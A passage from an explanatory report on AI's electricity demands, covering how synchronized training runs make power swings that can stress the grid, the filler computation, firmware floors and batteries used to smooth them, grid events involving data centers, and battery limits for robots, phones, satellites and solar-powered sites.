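The effect also depends on whether chips or power is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, AI's electricity use is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the power each draws. Better software then does little to reduce electricity use, because owners have other work for any chips it frees. More efficient chips would reduce it only if each drew less power, but the maximum draw has risen from 700 W for the H100 to 1,200 W for the GB200. The IEA bases its projections on server shipments and expects annual shipments of AI chips to grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030.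 Even after allowing for substantial efficiency gains, it projects that AI-focused data centers will use about 465 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025.

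## Why does a training run's power draw swing, and how do batteries smooth it?

The GPUs in a large training run work and pause in step. Tens of thousands of chips can go from nearly full power to nearly idle and back within a second or two, repeatedly, for weeks. Even if the site stays under its power limit, generators and power lines were not designed for a customer whose draw changes that fast. Operators can smooth the swings with extra computation, chip settings or batteries.

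### One training step

Training repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times. Each GPU runs its share of a small batch of data through the model and compares the model's predictions with the correct answers. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each adjustable number should change to reduce the errors. This work is nearly all arithmetic, so the chips draw close to their rated power.

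The GPUs then exchange and combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. During the exchange, the arithmetic units are mostly inactive, so power draw falls close to its idle level until the next step begins.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large production job on H100 servers. Power draw can drop about once a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. It also drops when the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can resume after a failure, and when a job ends or crashes.

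Developers try to have GPUs exchange data while they calculate, but in most large runs the GPUs still spend some time waiting at the end of each step. Letting GPUs run ahead without waiting for each other would remove this pause, but it can make the model less accurate.

A training run's power swings are large because its GPUs raise and lower their draw at the same time. An ordinary data center runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so their changes in power draw mostly cancel. The total draw of 10,000 servers fluctuates only about 100 times as much as that of one server (the square root of 10,000) if they vary independently, but 10,000 times as much if they vary in step. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of Meta's GPUs are a few milliseconds apart even in synchronized training. These offsets smooth the fastest changes in total power but do little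 to reduce the drop when the GPUs pause for half a second.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 H100s might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. That is 700 W and 140 W per GPU, so the figures cover only the chips. At a site with 1 GW of IT power, the GPUs take about 570 MW. If a single job used all of them, the same 80% drop would cut the site's draw by about 460 MW.

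### Why slow swings worry grid engineers

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When demand falls faster than generators can reduce their output, the generators speed up, and the frequency of the alternating current rises above its normal level, which is 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in North America. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute. One of the H100 jobs that Jensen and colleagues measured hit a computing fault. On a 40 MW cluster, the same fault would cut the draw by 194 MW per second.

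A large grid has many generators to share the adjustment and can absorb a single drop of this size. Repeated swings are more dangerous because of resonance. A child's swing goes higher if each small push comes at the right moment, and parts of a power grid also have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

| Natural frequency | What oscillates |
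|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | The shafts of large turbines, which twist between their heavy sections |

Most of the variation in the measured training job's power draw was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. This range overlaps with the frequencies of long lines and neighboring generators, but not with those of turbine shafts, which can break if prolonged twisting weakens the metal. Abrupt swings, however, also have higher-frequency components. A draw that switches back and forth between two levels once a second also varies at 3, 5 and 7 Hz, and the 7 Hz component is a seventh as strong as the 1 Hz component. A large enough swing could therefore disturb the shafts too.

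The main precedent is an oscillation in January 2019 that began at a faulty generating unit in Florida and stopped only when operators shut the unit down. The unit's output swung by about 200 MW, less than the largest training jobs could now produce. Choukse and colleagues write that the event caused no serious disruption, while Jensen and colleagues write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Neither study documents a training run damaging a generator, so the evidence for this danger comes from measured power swings and known resonances.

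### What utilities limit

Utilities can set two kinds of limit on a large customer. The simpler one is a ramp limit, which caps how fast the draw may rise or fall:

|dP/dt| ≤ β

Here P is the site's power draw and β is the highest rate at which it may change, measured for example in megawatts per second. Utilities often pair this limit with a dynamic range, a band within which the draw may fluctuate freely.

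The other kind restricts the frequency content of the draw. Engineers treat the site's power over time as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies and cap the strength of the waves in the range that could cause resonance:

S(f) ≤ α for every frequency f above f_c

S(f) is the strength of the wave with frequency f, α is the cap, and f_c is the frequency at which the restriction begins. The critical range could be 0.1 to 20 Hz, but it varies between utilities because each grid has its own lines and generators.

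A ramp limit alone does not prevent resonance. Under a limit of 10 MW per second, a site's power draw could still swing smoothly by almost 13 MW once every four seconds, which is within the range of frequencies at which regions of a grid oscillate. A limit on frequency content does not replace a ramp limit, because a single shutdown can be too abrupt for the generators even if it does not repeat.

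### Filler computation and power floors

The quickest fix to install is software that gives the GPUs pointless work whenever they would otherwise sit idle. Choukse and colleagues built one such program, Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when the activity drops. The GPUs' standard power readings are reliable only every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to catch swings at the upper end of the critical range.

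Firefly could hold a GPU's draw at up to its full rated power while slowing training by less than 5%. But it used many CPU cores, and a crash in the filler program could also crash the training job on the same GPU. Cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly, so a cloud provider cannot run such a program without their cooperation.

Meta's filler runs all the time because the company's engineers decided that triggering it at each pause would require too many changes to their training software. It works only on data in the GPU's registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, so it takes up no space in the chip's main memory. It also times its own instructions. A slowdown means the training job needs the same arithmetic units, so the filler stops using them.

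The filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, almost enough to offset an 80% drop from Meta's operating limit of 1,020 W. According to Ardestani and colleagues, it eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and slowed jobs by less than 3%. This is stronger evidence than a simulation or bench test, but the researchers do not report how much electricity the filler wastes.

Nvidia has built a similar function into the GB200's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. An operator can set how fast the chip's power draw may rise and fall, the minimum it must draw while a job runs, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. The chip's own power controller does the smoothing, so the response is quick and the training software needs no changes.

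Choukse and colleagues tested this on GB200s with an artificial on-off load and a floor at 65% of rated power. For realistic training, they simulated a 90% floor using power readings from the H100 job. The simulated floor raised energy use by 10.5%. That would add about 9.5 GWh to the 90 GWh training run worked out earlier, as much electricity as 900 American households use in a year.

Even at the highest floor the GB200 allows, 90% of rated power, a chip's draw can still vary by 20% of its rating, because brief peaks reach at least 110%. If a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the firmware alone cannot meet that limit. The smoothing hardware also wears out with use, and the chip tracks how much life that hardware has left. Choukse and colleagues expect it to last reasonably well compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that only real use will show whether it does.

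### How much storage does smoothing take?

Filler computation and power floors turn the spare power into heat. A battery can instead store it during a pause and return it when the chips resume computing, which also lowers the peak draw from the grid.

Suppose that a site's draw alternates between 100 MW and 20 MW, staying at each level for half a second. This is a 1 Hz swing with an average of 60 MW. For the grid to supply a steady 60 MW, the battery has to absorb 40 MW during each pause and deliver 40 MW during each burst of computing. Ignoring losses, the energy for each half-cycle is:

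40 MW × 0.5 s = 20 MJ = 5.6 kWh

That is less than a tenth of the energy an electric car's battery holds, but the power equals that of 4,000 home car chargers of 10 kW each.

A crash requires more energy. If the draw suddenly drops from 100 MW to 20 MW and the utility wants the change spread evenly over 30 seconds, the battery has to absorb the difference. It starts at 80 MW and shrinks steadily to zero:

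½ × 80 MW × 30 s = 1,200 MJ = 333 kWh

This is 60 times the energy of the 1 Hz swing but only twice the power. A sudden start requires the battery to supply the same amount of energy rather than absorb it, so the battery has to stay about half full.

Delivering the power is harder than storing the energy. The battery in Jensen and colleagues' system can discharge at no more than 2.4 times its capacity per hour, so a battery of this type would need a capacity of 33 MWh to deliver 80 MW. That is 100 times the energy that the ramp uses. A smoothing battery therefore has to discharge quickly, while storage that runs a site for hours also has to hold a lot of energy.

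Capacitors respond faster than batteries but store much less energy. Nvidia added them to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, where they cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. A half-second pause is too long for the capacitors to cover, so the GB300 also limits how fast the chips' power draw can rise and burns extra power to slow its fall.

Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in each rack. The equipment between the rack and the grid then carries a steady load, and if one battery fails, only one rack's swings get through. A single battery for the whole site would not benefit from averaging over many racks, because the racks all swing together. The team simulated rack storage but did not build it. They suggest using the storage for the regular swings and leaving starts and stops to the chips' firmware, since enough storage for those rare events would be expensive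 and bulky.

### Testing a rack battery

Jensen and colleagues at Stanford University built EasyRider, a system that sits between a rack and the rest of the site's power supply. Coils and capacitors filter out changes faster than about 4 Hz, and a lithium iron phosphate battery handles slower ones. Sensors detect each change in the rack's draw and trigger the battery without waiting for software.

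The prototype supplies up to 10 kW, less than a tenth of what a modern AI rack draws. The researchers set a ramp limit of 10% of rated power per second and replayed the power pattern of the H100 job from the Microsoft study. The draw from the grid never changed faster than the limit, even when the job ended, and its frequency components above 2 Hz stayed below the chosen cap. If every rack at a site changes its draw by no more than 10% of its rated power per second, the whole site stays within the same percentage limit. The results for a 40 MW cluster were calculated from this principle.

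They also derived how much battery capacity a rack needs:

capacity ≥ ε × P ÷ (γ × β)

P is the rack's rated power, ε is the largest share of it that can disappear at once, β is the ramp limit as a fraction of rated power per second, and γ is the share of the battery's capacity that the system may use. For a 10 kW rack with drops of 80% and a ramp limit of 10% per second, the battery must absorb 80 kJ, or 22 Wh. If the battery has to stay between 40% and 60% full, γ is 0.2 and the required capacity is 111 Wh.

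For a 100 MW site, the same formula gives 222 kWh of energy to absorb, which is less than the 333 kWh calculated above because EasyRider's ramp is steep at first and then levels off.

The prototype's battery needs at least 4.2 kWh of capacity to deliver 10 kW at its maximum discharge rate. To smooth the power draw, it has to absorb 22 Wh, or 0.5% of that capacity, which is consistent with the team's statement that smoothing uses less than 1%.

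Emptying and refilling a battery every few seconds would soon ruin it, but the very shallow cycles used in smoothing, at around half charge, do little damage. The researchers fed the battery's current during smoothing into an aging model. For one measured H100 job, the model predicted that the battery would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity. For a job with deeper and more frequent swings, it predicted about ten years, still longer than GPUs usually stay in service. Batteries also age when idle, so the 60-year figure suggests only that something other than cycling will end the battery's life.

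Small losses and sensor errors gradually push the battery away from half charge. In one test, it drifted to 62% after a few hours. A control program that sends tiny corrective currents brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes.

In a test on two old GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler computation. Most of the saving came from the warm-up period that the filler needed before training started. Warm-up is a far smaller share of a run that lasts several weeks, so the saving would probably be smaller.

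The prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, storage for a 120 kW GB200 rack would cost $42,000, just over 1% of the rack's estimated $3.7 million price. Jensen and colleagues calculate that batteries for a 30 MW cluster would cost $10.5 million, and that avoiding 5% waste there would save $1.3 million a year in electricity. At that rate, the savings would take about eight years to cover the cost of the batteries.

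Avoiding slowdowns is a better reason to buy batteries. A filler program that slows a rack by 3% wastes $111,000 worth of hardware, and the battery would pay for itself by avoiding a slowdown of 1.1%. This assumes the price per watt stays the same for a full-size rack, which nobody can know from a single 10 kW unit.

### When data centers drop off the grid

As a last resort against resonance, Choukse and colleagues propose monitoring the site's power draw for dangerous frequencies and disconnecting part of the load if slowing the chips does not help. At a gigawatt site, this could also destabilize the grid, because a very large load would disappear. Data centers of all kinds already cause such losses of load when they switch to backup power during dips in grid voltage.

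The largest case so far in the region of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose. Preliminary findings from Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and engineers at Dominion, the local utility, suggest that badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. Protective equipment cut off the fault within about 50 milliseconds, as designed, and then tried several times to switch the line back on.

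Data centers responded to the disturbance by moving 2,970 MW of load to backup power. The drop in load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. That total was almost 4% of the load on PJM's whole grid and 22% of the load in Dominion's area.

The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, close to the 60.1 Hz that Jensen and colleagues give as the top of the normal range. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour. The event caused no serious harm, but similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 had involved only about 1,500 MW each. Jensen and colleagues cite the Texas grid operator's estimate that a sudden loss of 2,000 to 2,600 MW could destabilize its smaller grid and start a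 chain of blackouts.

In July 2024, a failed part on a transmission line caused six faults in 82 seconds, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. A 100 MW site would need at most 1.8 kWh to get through the longest dip without grid power, and about 11 kWh for six dips of that length. The batteries in a data center's backup system hold far more than that.

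Data centers disconnect from the grid mainly because of how their owners have set their protective equipment. Switching to backup power at the first sign of trouble keeps the servers safe, and an owner has little reason to wait. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centers disconnect too early after faults that the grid clears normally. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through a disturbance "ride-through." Wind and solar plants also once disconnected too early, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

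The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, had already issued its highest-level alert in May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert followed sudden losses of load and large oscillations, which develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to react. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC also examined 33,282 MW of operating data centers and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance.

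The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They should:

- collect detailed data on each computing site, including its protective settings, backup systems and fastest expected ramps
- study how much of this load the grid can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make large amounts drop off
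- review a site again when it grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training
- test new sites before normal operation, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%
- make sure that ordinary, correctly cleared faults do not cause a loss of load, and work with data center owners to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows
- install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances
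- set up direct communication with the sites' operators.

In its alert, NERC asks for ramp rates in megawatts per minute. This unit suits a site starting up or shutting down, but it can hide the swings of a training job, whose power draw may rise and fall by the same amount dozens of times a minute. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the advice, and the alert places no duties on data center owners.

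On July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year. As written in October, the standards would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM's filings include its own ride-through rules for large computing sites.

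NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that owners must provide, but they do not specify what voltage dips a data center must withstand. In July, a NERC working group published draft minimum requirements for withstanding voltage dips and for how a site should resume drawing power after a fault. PJM expects these requirements to become part of the mandatory standards in 2027.

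## What happens when a system uses energy faster than its battery recharges?

The batteries that smooth a training run's power swings return energy within seconds of storing it, but a robot, phone or satellite runs on its battery for much longer. If it uses energy faster than the battery recharges, it eventually has to stop, slow down or send its computing to another machine. A data center that relies on solar power alone has the same problem every night.

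### Working time and charging time

The battery's capacity E, the system's draw D, the charging power C and the charging efficiency η determine how long such a system can work. The charging efficiency is the share of the charging energy that the system can use later, and this section assumes it is 90%.

A system that runs while it charges drains its battery only at the difference between D and C:

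running time = E ÷ (D − C)

If C is at least as large as D, the battery never runs down.

Many systems can't work while they charge, because they have to stay at a charger. They work for E ÷ D and then charge for E ÷ ηC, which gives:

share of time working = ηC ÷ (ηC + D)

Others have a small constant supply and work in bursts. The supply covers part of the draw during a burst and refills the battery between bursts. The burst lasts E ÷ (D − C) and the rest lasts E ÷ ηC:

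share of time working = ηC ÷ (D − C + ηC)

The table applies the formulas to a device that draws 100 W and charges at 50 W.

| Arrangement | Battery | Working spell | Time to refill | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to charge | 100 Wh | 1 h | 2 h 13 min | 31% |
| Stops to charge | 200 Wh | 2 h | 4 h 27 min | 31% |
| Constant supply | 100 Wh | 2 h | 2 h 13 min | 47% |
| Constant supply | 200 Wh | 4 h | 4 h 27 min | 47% |

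Doubling the battery capacity E doubles both the working time and the recharge time, so the share of time the device can work stays the same. In the long run, only a lower draw, more charging power or better efficiency increases that share.

A larger battery can still power a two-hour task that a smaller one cannot, and its owner can charge it at night. It can also usually take more charging power, which raises the share if the battery was limiting the charging rate. On a robot, though, the extra weight raises D.

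### What limits the charging power

Heat is usually the first limit on how fast a battery can recharge. The heat from a battery's internal resistance grows with the square of the current, so charging twice as fast produces four times as much heat per second. Fast charging also wears the battery, especially in the cold, when lithium can build up as metal on an electrode instead of entering it. Chargers therefore reduce the current as a battery gets close to full.

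Even gentle charging causes some wear. Phone batteries keep about 80% of their original capacity after 500 to 1,000 full cycles, according to *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026).

The charger and the supply behind it also limit how fast a battery recharges. An ordinary American wall socket provides at most about 1.8 kW. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that backup batteries in data centers usually recharge at no more than 20% to 25% of the power they can deliver, because of limits on the cells and on the current the equipment can take in. Each minute on battery at full power therefore takes at least four or five minutes to recharge.

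### Humanoid robots

The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for two to four hours on a charge (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). The American company Figure claims five hours at peak performance for its latest model, which has a 2.3 kWh battery (*F.03 Battery Development*). That is an average draw of 460 W.

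The battery can charge at up to 2 kW, which needs active cooling. At that rate it would fill in about 77 minutes, and the robot could work 80% of the time, or 19 hours a day. In practice charging takes longer because the current falls toward the end. The robot loses this time because it has to stand at the charger. If it worked plugged in, it could run indefinitely, since the charger supplies over four times as much power as the robot uses.

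Other manufacturers have tried to shorten the stop. Agility Robotics says its warehouse robot Digit 5 works for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge, according to Fakti.bg's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*. Boston Dynamics' Atlas replaces its own battery in under three minutes, according to the Vietnamese article *Robot Atlas tự thay pin, làm việc liên tục không cần người*. The shares below are calculated from the manufacturers' figures.

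| Robot | Working spell | Stop | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 5 h | 77 min to charge | 80% |
| Digit 4 | 2 parts | 1 part to charge | 67% |
| Digit 5 | 90 min | 9 min to charge | 91% |
| Atlas, normal work | 4 h | 3 min to swap | 99% |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 h | 3 min to swap | 98% |

Digit's ratio of working to charging time improved fivefold between the two versions, but its working time rose by about a third because the earlier version already worked two-thirds of the day. Agility expects the newer version to work just over 20 hours a day. Fast charging also requires a high-power supply. A robot that draws 460 W while working and works ten times as long as it charges has to store energy at 4.6 kW.

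Swapping moves the slow part off the robot. A single spare battery is enough if it fills before the other one runs out.

A walking robot's motors usually use more energy than its computer. The literature review *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) found that motors were the main energy consumer in robots generally, followed by computing. *ToddlerBot* (2025), which describes a small open-source humanoid, budgets 60 W for the motors during walking and 15 W for the computer and camera, a fifth of the total.

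A humanoid robot also uses a lot of energy while idle. In *Stay Seated* (2026), a robot with a 421 Wh battery drew 111 W standing still, enough to empty the battery in 3.8 hours. Sitting down saved only 10 W, which would add 22 minutes. Each power figure comes from a single one-minute measurement, but they suggest that most of the standing draw goes to something other than holding the robot up. The Unitree G1 humanoid draws 135 W at rest, including its computing boards, according to *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026).

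On light, wheeled robots, the computer can use more power than the motors. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) studied a wheeled robot with an arm and a 216 Wh battery, whose motors and sensors drew 30 W. Powerful onboard computers drained the battery up to 160% faster than a 6 W board that only sends data to a remote server. The 160% figure implies that the powerful computer draws about 64 W and shortens battery life from six hours to 2.3. In a robot like Figure's, 64 W would be only 14% of the total draw, and removing it would extend battery life from five hours to 5.8.

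A weaker onboard computer is a poor way to save energy. Pohland's team compared Nvidia's Jetson Thor with the older Jetson Orin and found that the Orin drew only slightly less power. The Orin took 440 milliseconds to plan each set of movements, against 144 for the Thor. This delay made the robot arms move jerkily, and their success rate at passing a roll of tape from one arm to the other and boxing it fell from 80% to 30%. The Orin's 32 GB of memory also could not hold the roughly 50 GB of models needed for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects.

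A robot can save battery by sending its computation elsewhere, but it then depends on a network. Three camera streams, compressed without losing detail, needed about 100 megabits per second. With a desktop-sized server nearby, adding network delays averaging 10 milliseconds each way lowered the success rate from 80% to 70%. A faster data center GPU made up for the delay, and one could serve four robots about as quickly as if each had its own Thor. Pohland and colleagues also found that stronger compression, which discards some detail, made the arms less accurate, so it is hard to save battery this way over a weak connection.

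### A language model on a phone

A phone has to fetch 1 to 3 GB of data from memory for every token it generates, according to *MNN-AECS* (2025), and fetching this data uses much of the energy.

An iPhone 14 Pro running a model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) uses about 3 milliampere-hours of charge, or 0.1% of its battery, for 100 tokens, according to *AgentStop* (2026). At a battery voltage of 3.87 V, that is 42 J, or 0.42 J per token. If the phone did nothing else, a full charge would produce around 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

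*EnerInfer* (2026) cites a human reading speed of about 4.8 tokens per second. A phone generating text at that speed would use 2 W and empty its battery in about six hours. An ordinary 20 W charger can easily keep up, so a plugged-in phone won't run out of energy, but it may get too hot. Charging also adds heat, and designers try to keep the back of a phone below 42 °C.

When a phone gets too hot, it slows its processor. Answers then take longer, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that long sessions can use more energy in total as a result. It suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone reaches a set temperature, or shortening the answers.

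Phones can also train models, but the battery limits how long they can run. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a finished model, at a steady 4.3 W. A full charge supplied about 52 kJ, enough for three hours and 20 minutes of training. The longest job ran out of energy 55% of the way through. Training used 0.04 J per token, a tenth of what the iPhone used for writing. The phones and models differ, but the main reason is probably that training processes hundreds of tokens each time it reads the model, while writing processes one.

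Processing a prompt should have the same advantage, but on phones it often uses more energy per token than generating a response. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) attributes this to fixed start-up work, which adds the most energy per token when prompts are short.

On a phone, the main compromise is using a smaller model. Guégain and Coignion tested 18 versions of small models on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14. Moving from 1 or 1.7 billion parameters to 3 or 4 billion raised the energy per token by 132% on average and accuracy by 89%. Storing each parameter in 4 bits used the least energy. Using 2 bits made the models much less accurate without reliably saving energy. Guégain and Coignion suggest that apps use a larger model when the phone is charged and a smaller one when the battery is low.

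The same study also found that phones use three times as much energy per token as a server that handles many requests together, but less than a server that handles one request at a time. Sending requests to a server that batches them therefore saves energy overall and spares the phone's battery. Someone who drained a full charge on local AI every day would use up the battery's 500 to 1,000 charge cycles in 1.4 to 2.7 years.

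### Satellites in Earth's shadow

Some Earth-observation satellites analyze their own images because they can contact a ground station for only a few minutes per orbit. Over time, they can use only as much energy as their solar panels collect.

Erol and Mahajan (2026), in *Equinox*, simulate satellites with a 100 Wh battery, a solar panel with a peak output of 120 W and an Nvidia Jetson computer that draws 15 W when idle and up to 60 W at full power. Each orbit takes 94 minutes, about 33 of them in Earth's shadow.

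At full power, the computer uses only a third of the battery (33 Wh) while the satellite is in Earth's shadow, but recharging is harder. *Unseen Cost of Space Computing* (2026) models satellites whose panels always face directly away from Earth, so sunlight strikes them at an angle for most of the orbit. A 120 W panel mounted this way would average at most 38 W over an orbit (120 ÷ π). After battery losses, the satellite could sustain a draw of about 36 W. If nothing else on board used power, the computer could run at full power a little under half the time, even with a larger battery.

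The simulated satellites take more pictures than they can process, so a scheduler must select which ones to process. One scheduler that always worked on the most valuable images but gave little weight to battery level kept the battery at an average of 17%, just above the 15% cutoff. Another scheduler, Equinox, raises the minimum value an image must have to be processed as the battery drains, so routine environmental monitoring stops first and fire detection last. Equinox also passes work to neighboring satellites in sunlight. It processed 31% more images than the simpler scheduler and kept the battery at 37% on average.

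Saving too much energy can also cause a system to miss events. Another scheduler in the comparison kept the batteries 85% full but detected only 49% of the events that the satellites could have seen, while Equinox detected 74%. These results come from a three-day simulation of 143 satellites, which based the computer's behavior on measurements of a real Jetson.

Batteries in orbit also wear quickly. On a 94-minute orbit, a battery goes through over 5,500 charge cycles a year, so operators use only part of its capacity each time. Heat is another limit because a satellite can lose it only by radiation, which works poorly for small satellites with little surface area (*Trabant*, 2025).

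### A gigawatt through the night

Most data centers have batteries only for emergencies. When the grid fails, the batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over within milliseconds. They usually hold enough energy for a few minutes and typically have to last only the seconds it takes diesel generators to start. Larger battery systems can run a site for one to four hours, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

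Running on sunlight alone requires far more. Suppose a data center draws 1 GW of facility power around the clock and has ten hours of sun and 14 hours of darkness:

energy used at night = 1 GW × 14 h = 14 GWh

energy to store by day = 14 GWh ÷ 0.9 = 15.6 GWh

charging power = 15.6 GWh ÷ 10 h = 1.56 GW

The panels also have to run the data center while they charge the battery, so they need to supply an average of 2.56 GW for ten hours. A five-minute UPS for the same site would hold 0.08 GWh, and a four-hour battery would hold 4 GWh.

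At this scale, the bottleneck is the solar panels, not the batteries' charging speed. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* models solar-powered sites with battery units that each store 240 MWh and can deliver 60 MW. Storing 15.6 GWh would take 65 units, with a combined power of 3.9 GW. At a site that gets the equivalent of five hours of full-strength sunlight a day, generating 25.6 GWh daily requires about 5.1 GW of panels. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover 86 square kilometers, nearly one and a half times the area of Manhattan.

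Announced projects have much less storage. Google has contracted to buy the output of an Arkansas project with 1.6 GW of solar panels and 1.9 GWh of batteries, according to Investing News Network's *AI Power Crunch Spurs Off-Grid Battery Boom* (2026). Those batteries could run a 1 GW site for less than two hours, and the project feeds the public grid anyway.

OpenAI's planned 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas, would run on new solar power and batteries built by SB Energy. By the calculation above, it would need almost 19 GWh of storage for each night. pv magazine USA's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026) lists SB Energy's entire storage pipeline as just over 12 GWh, so the site will presumably need another source of power at night.

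### Cloudy weeks and the cost of storage

A battery sized for one night can't power a site through a week of bad weather. If clouds halve the panels' output, the 1 GW site still has enough power by day but has only 2.8 GWh left to store each day, which provides 2.5 GWh at night. The site falls 11.5 GWh short every night, or 57 GWh over five days, which is nearly four times the storage needed for a normal night.

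Doubling the number of panels would also make up the shortfall, but it would waste a lot of power on clear days. If clouds blocked four fifths of the light, the site would need five times as many panels.

The cost therefore depends more on the worst stretch of weather than on the year's total sunshine. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* compares two places with nearly the same annual sunlight. Solar power with batteries costs $0.21 per kWh at a dry site in western Colorado and $0.61 at a foggy one in northern California. Across the United States, costs correlate much more closely with sunlight on the worst five days than with the annual average. The estimates use a typical year's weather and were about 4.5% too low when tested against real years from 2010 to 2023.

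For a site with 100,000 GPUs in West Texas, the study estimates $0.33 per kWh with conventional alternating-current equipment and $0.27 if the whole site runs on direct current. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the second design needs no inverters and loses less energy in conversion. Some of its protective equipment is not yet on the market, so the higher figure is the safer guide for now. Both figures are in 2022 dollars and assume the owner replaces the batteries once, after 13 years.

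Grid power in Houston costs $0.055 per kWh in the same study. A year's electricity for a 1 GW site would cost about $2.4 billion at $0.27 per kWh and under $0.5 billion at Houston's rate. But an H100 uses about 1 kWh an hour with cooling and rents for $2.40 an hour, so the more expensive power adds only about $0.21 an hour, or 9% of the rent. Some developers may accept the extra cost, since the study expects solar sites to take only two years to build.

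*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic cost estimate, only slightly above that of gas turbines, but says the approach works much less well in the north. It also says data center operators will probably demand very strong evidence before relying on a variable source.

Lithium batteries are an expensive way to cover rare cloudy spells. A battery that covers the night spreads its cost over 365 cycles a year. Extra batteries needed only five times a year cost about 70 times as much per kilowatt-hour delivered. Long-duration storage is designed to cost very little per kilowatt-hour of capacity, even if it wastes more energy. One candidate is the flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid, so adding capacity mainly means adding liquid. Mohammadi and colleagues consider flow batteries in salt caverns promising for data centers.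 Google is backing a West Virginia project that combines solar power with long-duration storage from Eos Energy, as Bonner (2026) reports in *Google partners with MN8 Energy and Eos on West Virginia solar-plus-LDES project*.

### When idle chips are cheaper than batteries

Leaving chips idle every night would cost more than powering them. At $2.40 an hour, 14 idle hours cost $33.60 per GPU. The 14 kWh needed to keep each GPU running would cost less than $8, even at twice the West Texas price.

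Letting the chips stand idle for up to 88 hours a year is usually cheaper than adding enough panels and batteries to run them through the worst few days. Raising a site's uptime from 90% to 99% gives each GPU 10% more working hours, which at the rental price are worth about $0.20 for each kWh the site uses. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* finds that the extra panels and batteries cost less than this in every US climate zone it tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about $0.02 per kWh, and the study finds no location where that covers the added cost.

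This result depends on the value of the chips and the kind of work they do. For older GPUs that rent for $0.50 an hour, going from 90% to 99% would be worth only about $0.04 per kWh, and many sites would do better to accept more idle time. A training run can save its state and continue when the sun returns, but a chatbot needs power whenever people use it.

The study also assumes that a site never adjusts its computing to the weather. With a large battery, operators have hours of warning before it runs out, enough to pause less important jobs or move them to another site. They can also slow the chips instead of stopping them, which makes the stored energy last longer with a smaller loss of speed.

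## Is electricity what limits the growth of AI computing?

An operator can slow its chips or pause jobs when one site runs short of power. Well-informed people disagree about whether the AI industry as a whole is short of power. Meta's engineers say power is what limits growth, while the company that makes most of the advanced AI chips says it is the supply of chips.

### What a binding limit looks like

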